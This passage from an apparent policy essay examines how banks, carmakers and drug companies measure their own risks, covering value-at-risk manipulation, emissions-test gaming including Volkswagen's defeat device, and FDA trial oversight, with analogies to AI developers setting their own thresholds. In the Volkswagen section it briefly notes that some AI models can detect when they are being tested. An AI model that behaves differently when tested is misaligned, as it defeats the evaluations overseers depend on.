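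In May, JPMorgan returned to the old model and restated the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The bank's inquiry found that a spreadsheet in the new model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the volatility it calculated. Staff had started work on the new model in 2011, before the bank broke its limit, and may have sincerely believed that the old one overstated risk. But it is hard to imagine a reading of $264 million lasting as long without someone checking the spreadsheet.

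In this case, JPMorgan controlled both the risk limit and the measurement, as an AI developer does, and it changed both within a month.

### Evidence that risk weights are still useful

Banks' own risk estimates can be biased and still be quite informative. Korsgaard (2019), in *Risk and Risk Weights*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, took a more favourable view of them than most earlier research. He used the European Banking Authority's 2018 stress test, in which 48 large banks estimated their losses in a severe recession. The banks' average risk weights at the start of the test explained slightly more than half of the differences in their projected credit losses.

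That result could be circular, because the banks calculated their losses themselves, often with the same or similar models. So Korsgaard also estimated how volatile each bank's assets were from the movements of its share price, which the bank cannot choose. Banks with lower risk weights did have less volatile assets, which surprised him. Earlier studies had found only a weak link. He thinks this is partly because the researchers controlled for factors such as profitability, which reflect a bank's risk, and so removed part of the effect they were looking for.

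The paper also found that risk weights predicted losses less well than the market measure did, especially at banks with internal models. A strong link between risk weights and risk shows only that riskier banks tend to report more risk. If every bank reported half its true risk, their reports would still rank them correctly by risk, but all of them would have too little capital.

The German evidence fits this reading. Behn and colleagues found that the approved models predicted which borrowers would default better than the unapproved ones did, even though the approved models' estimates were too low overall. Korsgaard cites other work in which internal models were associated with stronger risk management. A supervisor who abolished the models would lose this information, so most reforms since the financial crisis try to limit how much a bank can benefit from a low estimate.

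### Back-testing

The oldest of these fixes is to compare a bank's value-at-risk with its actual trading results. Under rules the Basel Committee introduced in 1996, supervisors count the days, out of about 250 trading days, on which the bank lost more than its reported value-at-risk. If there were four or fewer, the bank's capital requirement is 3 times its average value-at-risk. The multiplier rises in steps with more such days, reaching 4 at ten or more.

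If a bank's model is accurate, its daily losses will exceed the one-in-100 figure 2.5 times a year on average, and there is an 11 per cent chance that bad luck alone will raise its multiplier. If losses exceed the figure twice as often as they should, the bank still has a 44 per cent chance of keeping the lowest multiplier. This second bank's value-at-risk is about 12 per cent too low, assuming daily results follow a normal distribution.

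The penalty is also too small to stop a bank that underreports by more. With the same distribution, a bank that reports half its true value-at-risk would have losses above the reported figure about 31 times a year and get the highest multiplier, 4. It would then hold capital equal to 2 times its true value-at-risk, compared with 3 times if it had reported accurately. It still saves a third, unless the supervisor withdraws permission to use the model. Supervisors can do that, and when losses exceed the reported figure ten or more times in a year, they are supposed to assume that something is wrong with the model. But Begley and colleagues found their pattern of underreporting while these rules were in force.

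The check is slower for loans because a loan portfolio produces only one default rate a year, while a trading desk produces 250 results. German banks had to compare their estimates with actual defaults every year and adjust their models if the two were inconsistent, but the gap between them lasted at least five years. The bias is much harder to find in one portfolio than in 238,000 observations. Behn and colleagues point out that supervisors examined one model at a time, with few defaults in each, and did not see the interest rates on the loans.

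### The European Central Bank's review of models

Supervisors can also inspect banks' risk models. The European Central Bank took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014, and in 2017 it began the Targeted Review of Internal Models. The review involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff, according to Behn and colleagues.

When the review ended in 2021, the central bank reported that the review had increased risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12 per cent for the models concerned. At a capital requirement of 8 per cent, that is €22 billion of capital. Not all of the increase was drift, because inspectors were looking for weaknesses and some of the increase was a margin of caution for models with poor data. The examinations also took several years, and a bank can develop new habits after the inspectors leave.

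### The leverage ratio

The leverage ratio does not depend on the bank's risk estimates. Under Basel III, the reforms that followed the financial crisis, a bank needs high-quality capital equal to at least 3 per cent of its total exposures. For the €10 million loan in the example, that is €300,000. This is less than the risk-based requirement at either estimate, so the ratio would not undo the saving from cutting the estimate to 0.5 per cent. The ratio exceeds the risk-based requirement for loans that look extremely safe. At an estimated probability of default of 0.05 per cent, the risk weight is 19.65 per cent and the risk-based requirement is only about €157,000.

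Critics of a flat minimum argue that it encourages banks to take more risk, because it requires the same capital for a safe loan as for a risky one. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang tested this on European banks in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability* (2017). Banks close to the minimum did take somewhat more risk, but the extra capital they held more than offset it, and they were less likely to get into serious trouble. This supports using the leverage ratio alongside the risk-based rules, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if the ratio replaced them.

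### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a more direct limit, the *output floor*. A bank's risk-weighted assets, as calculated with internal models, cannot be less than 72.5 per cent of what the standard approach would give. The committee's current rules also raise the minimum probability of default that a bank may enter for most loans to 0.05 per cent, from 0.03 per cent under Basel II.

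The standard risk weight for a company without a credit rating is 100 per cent, so for the example loan the floor is 72.5 per cent, or €580,000 of capital. If the bank estimates a 1 per cent probability of default, its risk weight is 92 per cent and the floor makes no difference. If it lowers the estimate to 0.5 per cent, the floor raises the risk weight from about 70 to 72.5 per cent and the capital from €557,000 to €580,000. Lowering the estimate still saves the bank €159,000 of capital, compared with €182,000 without the floor.

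The floor has a much larger effect on loans that look very safe. At an estimate of 0.1 per cent, it raises the required capital from €237,000 to €580,000. These are also the loans on which German banks' estimates were furthest off. The drawback is that a bank whose borrowers really are that safe has to hold the same amount.

The floor applies to the bank's total risk-weighted assets, not to each loan. Suppose a bank has two €10 million loans and estimates a probability of default of 1 per cent for one and 0.5 per cent for the other. Its models give risk-weighted assets of €16.2 million, which is above the floor of €14.5 million (72.5 per cent of €20 million). If the true probability for the second loan is 1 per cent, the bank's capital requirement is €182,000 too low, and the floor does not correct this. A bank with many risky loans can therefore underestimate the risk of its other loans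 somewhat before the floor has any effect.

### Delays in the EU, the UK and the US

The floor was supposed to start in 2022 and reach its full level in 2027. The Basel Committee postponed both dates by a year during the Covid-19 pandemic, and most large jurisdictions then fell further behind. Behn and colleagues noted that bank lobby groups strongly resisted the reforms.

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1623* (2024) brought the floor into EU law. The floor started at 50 per cent in 2025, is 55 per cent in 2026 and will not reach 72.5 per cent until 2030. The 2026 level would not affect a bank whose loans all had a risk weight of 70 per cent. The EU has also postponed its new rules on trading risk twice, most recently to January 2027.

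A temporary exception weakens the EU floor further. Until the end of 2032, a bank can count a loan to an unrated company at 65 per cent instead of 100 per cent when it calculates the floor, as long as it estimates the company's probability of default at no more than 0.5 per cent. Even when the floor reaches its full level, this reduces it for the example loan from 72.5 to about 47 per cent. By lowering its estimate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, the bank would lower both its modelled risk weight and the floor, which is supposed to be outside its control.

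The EU may change the floor again. In its text of the law, the European Parliament (2023) called for the European Banking Authority to assess by the end of 2027 whether the floor should apply to a banking group as a whole or to each bank within it.

The UK's bank regulator, the PRA, will bring its new internal-model rules into force on 1 January 2027, two years later than it first proposed, so as of December 2026 the UK floor does not yet limit any British bank. The floor will also reach 72.5 per cent in 2030.

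The United States started from a stricter position. Since the financial crisis, its largest banks have had to meet both the full standard requirement and the one their own models produce, so a low estimate of credit risk cannot take their requirement below the standard one. The American debate is mostly about how high requirements should be. In 2023, regulators proposed rules that they expected to raise capital requirements for large banks by about 16 per cent. Banks campaigned hard against the plan, and in March 2026 the regulators withdrew it and issued three new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026).

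Koyluoglu (2026) acknowledges in *Looser Basel capital rules don't mean a windfall for bank shareholders* that the new proposals would reduce the capital banks need. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the proposals set no deadline for banks to comply. The Federal Reserve was still preparing its final rules on 1 December 2026, nine years after the Basel Committee agreed on its reforms, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

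## Carmakers that test their own emissions

European law prescribes a carmaker's emissions test in detail, including the car's speed at each second, so the carmaker has less freedom than a bank using an internal model. But the carmaker still prepares the car, and a wide gap developed between official carbon dioxide figures and what cars emitted on the road. Most of that gap came from legal practices. Volkswagen's cheating, which people often confuse with this problem, involved a different pollutant and was a crime.

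### Type approval and self-certification

A carmaker gets type approval from one EU member state, and the others then have to accept it. The carmaker usually pays a technical service, a testing company that the national authority recognises, to run the test or supervise it in the carmaker's own laboratory. Technical services want repeat business, so they have a reason to produce results the carmaker likes, as Tietge, Mock and colleagues point out in *From laboratory to road* (2017), written for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group.

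In the laboratory, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed series of speeds and a machine collects the exhaust. The rollers have to imitate the resistance of the air and the tyres. To measure this resistance, the maker takes the car to a test track, lets it coast from high speed and records how quickly it slows down. If the track test gives a low figure for resistance, the engine does less work in the laboratory and burns less fuel, as the ICCT's *Official vs. real-world road load in EU vehicle testing* (2016) explains. Under the old European test, regulators did not verify the track results and the public could not see them.

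The United States has no technical services of this kind. Carmakers test prototypes in their own laboratories, certify that the model complies and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeats about 15 to 20 per cent of the tests in its own laboratory. Carmakers must also test some cars that customers have already driven. The EPA can order recalls and seek fines. American rules are also much more explicit than the old European ones about how to prepare the test car.

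The spot checks catch some makers. In 2012, Hyundai and Kia lowered the fuel economy ratings of about 900,000 cars after EPA test results did not match theirs. According to the US government, the companies had run many coasting tests and used the favourable results instead of the average, and had used data from runs with a tailwind. The developer who tries five test set-ups and relies on the lowest reading is doing almost exactly the same thing. In 2014 the companies agreed to pay a $100 million penalty and gave up emissions credits worth about $200 million, without admitting wrongdoing.

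### The gap between the laboratory and the road

For about ten years, the EU relied on carmakers' voluntary promises to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, with little effect. It announced a binding standard in 2007, passed it in 2009 and phased it in from 2012 to 2015. Once fully in force, the standard limited the average new car to 130 grams per kilometre. No carmaker met it when it was announced, and if they had left their cars unchanged, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car.

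The industry officially met the 2015 target two years early, and the average new car's official emissions fell from 170 grams in 2001 to 118 grams in 2016. Tietge and colleagues estimated that emissions on the road fell only from 181 to 165 grams over the same period, less than 10 per cent.

The gap is the difference between road and official emissions, divided by official emissions. A car's carbon dioxide emissions depend almost entirely on how much fuel it burns, so they can be calculated from fuel records. Across 14 sets of data from eight countries, covering about 1.1 million cars, the gap for new cars rose from about 9 per cent in 2001 to 42 per cent in 2016. That year it was 45 per cent for company cars, whose drivers often don't pay for their own fuel, and 39 per cent for private cars.

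Among German drivers who recorded their fuel use on the website Spritmonitor, the difference between their cars' actual emissions and official ratings grew from 12 to 49 grams. Falling ratings therefore explain only part of the growth in the percentage gap. If every car emitted 12 grams more than its rating, the gap would be 7 per cent for a rating of 170 grams and 10 per cent for a rating of 118.

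Driving style did not cause most of the growth in the gap either. The gap was about 9 percentage points larger for people who described their driving as fast than for average drivers, and about 7 points smaller for economical drivers. But each group's share of drivers stayed about the same, and the gap grew in all of them.

### Legal ways to lower a test result

Engineers found many small ways to make a car perform better in the old test. They removed optional equipment to save weight, took off side mirrors and roof racks, taped over the seams in the bodywork and pumped up the tyres. TNO (2012), a Dutch research institute, lists others, including fitting low-resistance tyres, adjusting the wheel alignment, fully charging the battery and warming the laboratory before the start. A charged battery helps because the engine burns less fuel to power the generator.

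None of these practices depended on secrecy. The rules did not expressly forbid makers from modifying the test car, and an engineer could defend most of the choices. Testing without a roof rack, for example, was defensible because some customers buy the car without one. Makers also chose technology that suited the test, such as systems that switch off the engine when the car stops. These save more fuel in a test with a lot of stationary time than they do on a motorway.

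Transport & Environment, a campaign group, calculated that test flexibilities accounted for 5 percentage points of the gap in 2002, 15 points in 2010 and 24 points in 2014. Equipment that stays off during the test, such as air conditioning, added about 8 points, and technology that works better in the laboratory added 3. In the studies that Tietge and colleagues review, flexibilities consistently explain more than half of the gap. One study attributes over a third to the coasting tests alone, where independent testers measured higher resistance than carmakers had reported.

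This was threshold drift through measurement alone, since the limit stayed where the law had put it.

### What happened when the targets became binding

The best evidence that the targets caused the drift comes from Dutch fuel cards. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) uses data from 24 million visits to filling stations by about 266,000 drivers, most of them in company cars. At each visit, the driver swiped a card and typed in the car's mileage, so the economists could calculate the car's fuel consumption since the last visit and compare it with the official rating.

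The gap between official and on-road fuel consumption stayed between about 12 and 20 per cent for models released from 1998 to 2006, then rose to almost 55 per cent for models released in 2014. After 2006, official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres to less than 4, while on-road consumption fell only to 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee conclude that about 65 per cent of the improvement since the policy began was false.

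They compared different versions of the same model and allowed for the season, the distance people drove and the age of the car. The rise since 1998 was still between 34 and 46 points, depending on the method. They also considered whether people drive less carefully when fuel costs them less. If so, the gap should have grown faster for diesels, which use about 30 per cent less fuel, but it did not.

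The study cannot fully separate the effect of the EU standard from other causes. Every maker came under pressure at about the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands also introduced taxes based on the same ratings between 2008 and 2010. But these taxes probably don't excuse the makers, because they too rewarded low test results. The gap grew for each of the ten largest brands in the data.

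Competition made the problem worse. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, introducing a standard roughly tripled the profit a single maker could gain by gaming the test while its competitors were honest. Car buyers often gained too, even when they believed the misleading ratings, because makers that avoided expensive improvements could charge less. The extra emissions still harmed people, few of whom could complain about a particular car.

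*Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Reynaert, 2021) estimates that the standard cut actual emissions by 5 per cent instead of the intended 18. It also finds that stricter enforcement would have raised car prices and reduced profits but benefited society overall. National governments, however, had reasons to enforce the standard weakly. Germany lobbied for a standard that allowed heavier cars to emit more, which suited German carmakers, while France and Italy opposed it. The authorities that approved the cars belonged to the same governments, and a European Parliament inquiry largely blamed the car-producing countries for the enforcement failures.

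### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen cheated on emissions of nitrogen oxides, pollutants from diesel engines that damage lungs and contribute to smog. A car can remove most of them from its exhaust, but the equipment can use extra fuel or a chemical that the owner has to refill, and it can shorten the life of other parts. A *defeat device* is a part or piece of software that weakens the emissions controls in normal driving. American and European law both prohibited defeat devices, with limited exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage.

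Volkswagen's software checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Steering was a useful signal because official tests run the car on rollers, where the wheels turn but nobody steers. If the readings matched an official test, the software ran the emissions controls at full strength, and otherwise it weakened them. In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the code and found that it compared the distance driven over time with the known profiles of official tests. Volkswagen's engineers had labelled the function as related to engine noise. Some AI models can also detect when someone is testing them.

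The ICCT helped expose the cheating by accident. Its staff knew that European diesels were much dirtier on the road than in the laboratory, and wanted to show that the same makers could build clean ones for the United States, where the limits were stricter. They hired researchers at West Virginia University to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, all diesels, with portable equipment that measured the exhaust as the cars drove around California. The researchers also drove the Passat to Seattle and back.

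The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on most routes, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the measuring equipment was working and a diesel could comply. Both Volkswagens had passed emissions tests on rollers at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator.

The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen told regulators that a technical problem and unusual driving conditions had caused the high emissions, and in December it began a recall to update the software. California's regulators tested the repaired cars in 2015 and found that they still emitted too much. The regulators kept asking for an explanation, and they and the EPA refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until they got one. Volkswagen admitted on 3 September 2015 that it had used a defeat device, and the EPA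 announced the violation two weeks later. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including almost half a million in the United States with two-litre engines.

Regulators had good reason to look for defeat devices sooner. In 1998, seven makers of truck engines agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion after the US government accused them of using the devices. In 2011, scientists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published road tests in which diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the laboratory limit allowed. But US regulators mostly checked cars by repeating the standard laboratory tests, which the software was written to recognise. The European Parliament's inquiry found that national authorities in Europe had not looked for defeat devices at all.

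In a 2016 American settlement over the two-litre cars, Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion. About $10 billion of that was to buy back or repair the cars and compensate owners, and the rest was to reduce pollution and promote electric vehicles. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three crimes in the United States and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. American courts sent two employees to prison, and in 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud. The company's total costs have exceeded €30 billion.

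The 2016 US settlement cost Volkswagen about $31,000 per car. In Germany, prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018 over 10.7 million cars, or about €93 per car, nearly all of it to recover its profit from the cheating. Volkswagen also agreed to pay German owners up to €830 million. In Becker's terms, the expected penalty probably looked small in both countries because hardly anyone was checking until 2014.

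### Road tests and market surveillance

After the scandal, several governments tested other diesels. The UK government's *Vehicle emissions testing programme*, which used cars obtained independently of the makers, found no other company using software like Volkswagen's. But the newest diesels averaged about 500 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, more than six times the laboratory limit of 80.

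Some of this came from software that weakened the emissions controls in cold weather, which carmakers said was necessary to protect the engine. The EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted the exception for engine protection narrowly. In 2022 it ruled on the software update that Volkswagen had used to replace its original defeat device. The update ran the controls fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius, and the court held that such a system is unlawful if it would weaken the controls for most of the year. A court can therefore take several years to decide whether software is a legal flexibility or an illegal device.

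In 2017 the EU began to require road tests with portable equipment for new models. Traffic, weather and hills vary, so a maker cannot programme a car to recognise a road test as easily as a laboratory test. At first, a diesel could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre, and the EU later reduced the multiple to 1.43. The German motoring club ADAC found that diesels approved under the first stage of road testing emitted about three-quarters less nitrogen oxides than slightly older models that only had to pass in the laboratory.

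These road tests do not limit carbon dioxide, and a maker can still tune a prototype before approval. Under EU rules in force since 2020, each country must therefore also test a minimum number of cars already on the market. The European Commission can run its own tests, order recalls and fine makers up to €30,000 per car. The effect of this *market surveillance* is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many makers would have cheated without it. Such checks can find problems, though. In 2018, before the new rules, the German authority ordered Daimler to recall about 774,000 cars and vans across Europe over software the authority considered illegal. Daimler disputed this.

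### The stricter laboratory test

The EU also replaced its laboratory test between 2017 and 2020. The new test, the WLTP, is longer and faster, accounts for optional equipment and gives carmakers less freedom in how they prepare the car. The ICCT (2015) had predicted that the new test would roughly halve the carbon dioxide gap but might contain loopholes that could let the gap grow again.

Both predictions came true. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) used German drivers' Spritmonitor records and found a gap of 7.7 per cent in 2018 for cars approved under the new test, compared with 32.7 per cent under the old one. By 2022 the gap under the new test had grown to 14.1 per cent, an increase of more than 80 per cent in four years.

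The ICCT has since revised these figures down. Its latest report, by Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), also called *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, puts the gap in the German data at 11 to 12 per cent between 2021 and 2023, still with a rising trend. Most of the revision seems to come from a change in the factors used to convert litres of fuel into grams of carbon dioxide. The new factors are about 2.7 per cent lower for petrol and 1.8 per cent lower for diesel, which by itself would reduce a gap of 14.1 per cent to between 11 and 12. Independent researchers also have to make choices they can defend, but the ICCT published its factors, so anyone can check how they affect the results.

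During the changeover to the new test, carmakers had a reason to overstate their emissions. The EU planned to set each maker's 2025 target 15 per cent below its starting level under that test, so a higher starting level meant an easier target. The Joint Research Centre found that makers were starting tests with a flat battery and changing gear late, which raised results by 4.5 per cent on average and by up to 13 per cent, according to edie's *Carmakers gaming of emissions tests cost drivers 136bn*. Makers also switched off fuel-saving systems and declared higher values than they had measured, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Fake emissions tests cheat consumers and the environment* (2018). The makers' association, ACEA, said it agreed that nobody should inflate results on purpose.

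With the average inflation, a car that really emits 100 grams would have a starting figure of 104.5 grams. A 15 per cent cut from that figure gives a target of 88.8 grams, so the maker would need to reduce real emissions by only 11.2 per cent. A regulator who expects firms to bias a measurement in one direction can miss this, because the profitable direction depends on how the measurement is used.

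### Fuel meters in cars

Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a meter that records how much fuel they use and how far they travel. Carmakers collect the data wirelessly or when a car is serviced, and national authorities have also collected it at roadworthiness inspections since 2023. The latest dataset from the European Environment Agency (EEA) covers 9.9 million cars and vans.

The first results, for cars registered in 2021, showed a gap of 23.7 per cent for petrol cars and 18.1 per cent for diesels. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) gave a combined average of 21.2 per cent and concluded that the new laboratory test had about halved the gap, from around 40 per cent.

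The difference between petrol and diesel came largely from the sample. It contained only 7 per cent of the cars registered that year. Ford and Mercedes-Benz supplied more than 40 per cent of the sample, while most makers reported on fewer than one in 20 of their cars. The petrol and diesel cars in the sample were about 7 per cent heavier than average, and heavy cars tend to exceed their official values by more. Gaps for petrol cars also varied more between makers, from 10 to 32 per cent, so the petrol average depended more on which makers had sent data. Using records for 3.9 million cars from the same year, Díaz and colleagues found nearly equal gaps of 17.8 per cent for petrol and 17.5 per cent for diesel.

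Fuel meters still show a larger gap than the German drivers' records do, probably because Spritmonitor users mostly own smaller, private cars. The table lists the main measurements, and all its figures for the new test exclude plug-in hybrids.

| Cars registered or built in | Official test | Road data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 14 sources, eight countries | 9% |
| 2016 | Old | 14 sources, eight countries | 42% |
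| 2018 | Old | German drivers | 32.7% |
| 2018 | New | German drivers | 7.7% |
| 2022 | New | German drivers | 14.1%, later revised to 11–12% |
| 2021 | New | Fuel meters, first sample | 21.2% |
| 2021 | New | Fuel meters, larger sample | 18% |
| 2023 | New | Fuel meters, larger sample | 19% |

The fuel-meter gap grew only slightly from 2021 to 2023, and the 2023 figure is less certain because it covers only 13 per cent of that year's cars. Without a correction for which models were in the sample, the 2023 gap would be about 23 per cent. But the gap has a substantial effect on actual emissions. Díaz and colleagues estimate that between 2018 and 2023, official emissions of new cars fell by 28 per cent and actual emissions by 15 per cent, mainly because more people bought electric cars. Among cars with an engine, official emissions fell by 16 per cent and actual emissions by only 1 per cent.

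The meters have not stopped the gap from growing, because a maker does not yet pay anything if its gap grows. The Commission must assess by the end of 2026 whether it can correct for this from 2030. In a simple version, if a maker's gap grew from 15 to 20 per cent, the Commission would multiply the maker's official average by 1.20 / 1.15, so 100 grams would count as about 104. Dornoff and colleagues argue that the data would allow a correction as early as 2027, and that this correction would also make up for excess emissions from earlier years.

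### The carmakers' reply

Carmakers object that laboratory tests are meant to measure all cars under the same conditions so that people can compare them, not to predict everyone's driving. When the ICCT published its German figures in 2024, ACEA called the data "not fully representative" and said the only official source was the new fuel meters, which had not been running long enough to show a trend, according to Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*.

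Some gap between test results and fuel consumption on the road is unavoidable. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* describes how wind, rain, hills and traffic all affect fuel consumption, and no laboratory can reproduce them all. The Commission expected a gap of about 16 per cent under the new test. A steady gap does little harm to the policy, because legislators can allow for it when they set the limit. American regulators do something similar in fuel economy labels for consumers, which use results from five test cycles.

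But this does not explain why the gap more than quadrupled between 2001 and 2016. Neither the weather nor the way people drove changed that much. The official fuel-meter data later showed a larger gap than the German drivers' data had.

### Plug-in hybrids

The gap is largest for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery that the owner charges or on a petrol or diesel engine. Their official value depends heavily on the *utility factor*, the share of driving that the rules assume people do on electricity:

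official emissions = U × B + (1 − U) × E

where U is the utility factor, B is the car's emissions when it uses the charge in its battery and E is its emissions once the battery is empty. Suppose a car emits nothing on battery power and 180 grams on its engine. With a utility factor of 80 per cent, its official value is 36 grams. If its owner drives only 25 per cent of the distance on electricity, it actually emits 135 grams, nearly four times as much.

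This is close to what happens. Many owners, especially of company cars, rarely charge the battery, and the engine often runs even when there is charge left. The European Commission found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted only 23 per cent less than ordinary petrol and diesel cars. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* gives more recent figures, based on the official data.

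| Year of registration | Official emissions | Emissions on the road | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40 g/km | 139 g/km | 3.5 |
| 2023 | 28 g/km | 138 g/km | 4.9 |
| 2024 | 24 g/km | 145 g/km | 6.0 |

Official emissions fell by 40 per cent in three years while actual emissions rose slightly. A longer electric range raises the utility factor, so makers that fit bigger batteries get a lower official value whether or not drivers charge them. The fault here is mainly in the formula, which legislators wrote. A maker can follow it exactly and still get a figure that is far too low.

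A low official emissions value can also save a carmaker a lot of money. A carmaker that exceeds its target pays €95 for each gram over, multiplied by the number of cars it sells. If plug-in hybrids make up a tenth of its sales and a correction raises their official value by 40 grams, its average rises by 4 grams. If that puts it 4 grams over its target, it owes €380 per car, or €380 million on a million cars.

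The EU tightened the utility factor in 2025 and planned to tighten it again for newly approved models from 29 November 2026. Carmakers lobbied against the second step. The day before it was due, the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 (Rhein-Zeitung, *EU-Kommission will mehr Zeit für Plug-in-Hybrid-Hersteller*, 2026). The delay would apply to plug-in hybrids with a long electric range. The Commission said it wanted continuity in the calculations and would switch to data from actual driving in 2030 (Potter, *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*).

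The limit itself may loosen too. In November 2026, the European Parliament's environment committee voted to require new cars to cut emissions by 87.5 per cent by 2035, instead of 100 per cent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). Unlike AI developers, carmakers cannot rewrite their own limits, but they can lobby the people who do. These changes need a public vote or the agreement of national governments, whose representatives are due to vote on the plug-in hybrid delay on 8 December, according to the blogger LeRaffl (2026), in *Good on Paper*.

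## Drug companies that test their own drugs

A drug company has more freedom over its tests than a carmaker does, because no law prescribes the exact trial it must run. But a regulator sets the standard of proof and judges the results. This makes drugs the hardest case for the view that firms that measure their own risks end up with thresholds that suit them. Company-funded trials tend to favour the company's drug, but much of the distortion has appeared in medical journals, and the regulator has often recognised it.

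### From trial plan to approval

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it sends its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. The FDA can delay a trial or stop one already running, and the company must deal with the problem before it continues, as the FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions* explains.

The first trials look for side effects and a suitable dose. Later ones test whether the drug works. The last round before approval, phase 3, typically involves several hundred to about 3,000 people, according to the FDA. In most of these trials, participants are randomly assigned to get either the drug or a placebo or older treatment. Ideally the trial is also blind, meaning neither patients nor doctors know who got what. The trial plan, or *protocol*, names a *primary outcome*, the main result used to judge whether the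 trial succeeded.

The company then applies for approval and must report all its studies, including those that failed. The FDA takes up to 60 days to check that the application is complete. Doctors, statisticians and other specialists review it over the next six to ten months, according to the FDA's public guide, *Step 4*. Inspectors visit trial sites and look for invented, altered or missing data. A senior official makes the final decision. If the FDA approves the drug, it also works out the label with the company, and the label limits what the company can claim.

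The FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) describes how a company can ask the FDA to agree to its trial plan before the trial starts. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days, saying whether it accepts the critical points, such as which patients can join, what dose they get, what the trial measures and how the company will analyse the data. After the trial begins, the two sides can change the agreement only in writing. The FDA can cancel it without the company's consent only if it identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug. The FDA made more than 1,000 of these agreements between 1997 and 2016 and cancelled fewer than 1 per cent.

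This makes it harder for a company to loosen its standards and call the change recalibration. A company that wants to change the primary outcome partway through a trial has to persuade the FDA, which does not profit from the drug. If the company makes the change without the FDA's consent, the FDA no longer has to accept the trial's design. The agreement does not guarantee approval, because the FDA still has to judge the results.

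The FDA also routinely demands the data on each patient and recalculates the results itself, according to TranspariMED, which campaigns for open reporting of trials. Few other regulators do this. Companies that apply to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) normally send summaries or PDF lists of patient data, which are hard to analyse. The agency did not begin a pilot with structured data until July 2022, according to its *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*.

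The pilot had taken in five applications by the end of 2023. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* (2024) reports that in a survey of participants, 83 per cent saw some benefit in having the data from the start, such as noticing things the summaries did not show. These were opinions about applications that companies had volunteered, so they don't show how often a company's own analysis misleads a regulator.

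### Relenza in the United States and Sweden

A flu drug called Relenza provides better evidence. Its maker, Glaxo Wellcome, sent the same three main trials to the FDA and to the Swedish regulator, which assessed the drug on behalf of the European Union. *Why European and United States drug regulators are not speaking with one voice* (Mulinari and Davis, 2017) compares the two reviews. The table gives the median number of days before patients' symptoms eased.

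| Trial | Patients | Placebo | Relenza | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Hemisphere | 455 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Europe | 356 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| North America | 777 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 (not statistically significant) |

The largest trial found the smallest effect. Glaxo argued that this trial was "less positive" rather than negative, because among patients who really had flu the difference was a full day and came close to statistical significance. An FDA statistician tried other tests on the data, and the trend disappeared in most of them. Glaxo also listed other measures, such as cough and time with fever, on which Relenza had done significantly better in the same trial, though it had defined some of them after the trial. The FDA's medical reviewer was not convinced, since a company that checks enough measures will find a few good results by chance.

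Glaxo also wanted to combine the trials to show that Relenza reduced complications such as pneumonia. FDA staff read the forms for individual patients, found that the trials had recorded complications differently, and rejected the combined analysis. In Sweden, a single doctor relied largely on the company's summary tables and accepted it. The European label has said since 2001 that Relenza reduces complications, while the American label says that the trials showed no consistent difference. The first Swedish label also claimed a stronger effect in patients with certain heart conditions, although the few such patients had done better on the placebo in two of the three trials. Within months, the claim no longer appeared on the European label.

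This example covers only one drug, and the Swedish assessor declined to give an interview. The FDA approved Relenza in 1999 despite its closer reading and its own advisory committee's vote against the drug. The re-analysis still mattered because it limited what the company could claim.

### Company funding and favourable results

In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers that had compared trials of drugs and medical devices by funding source. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

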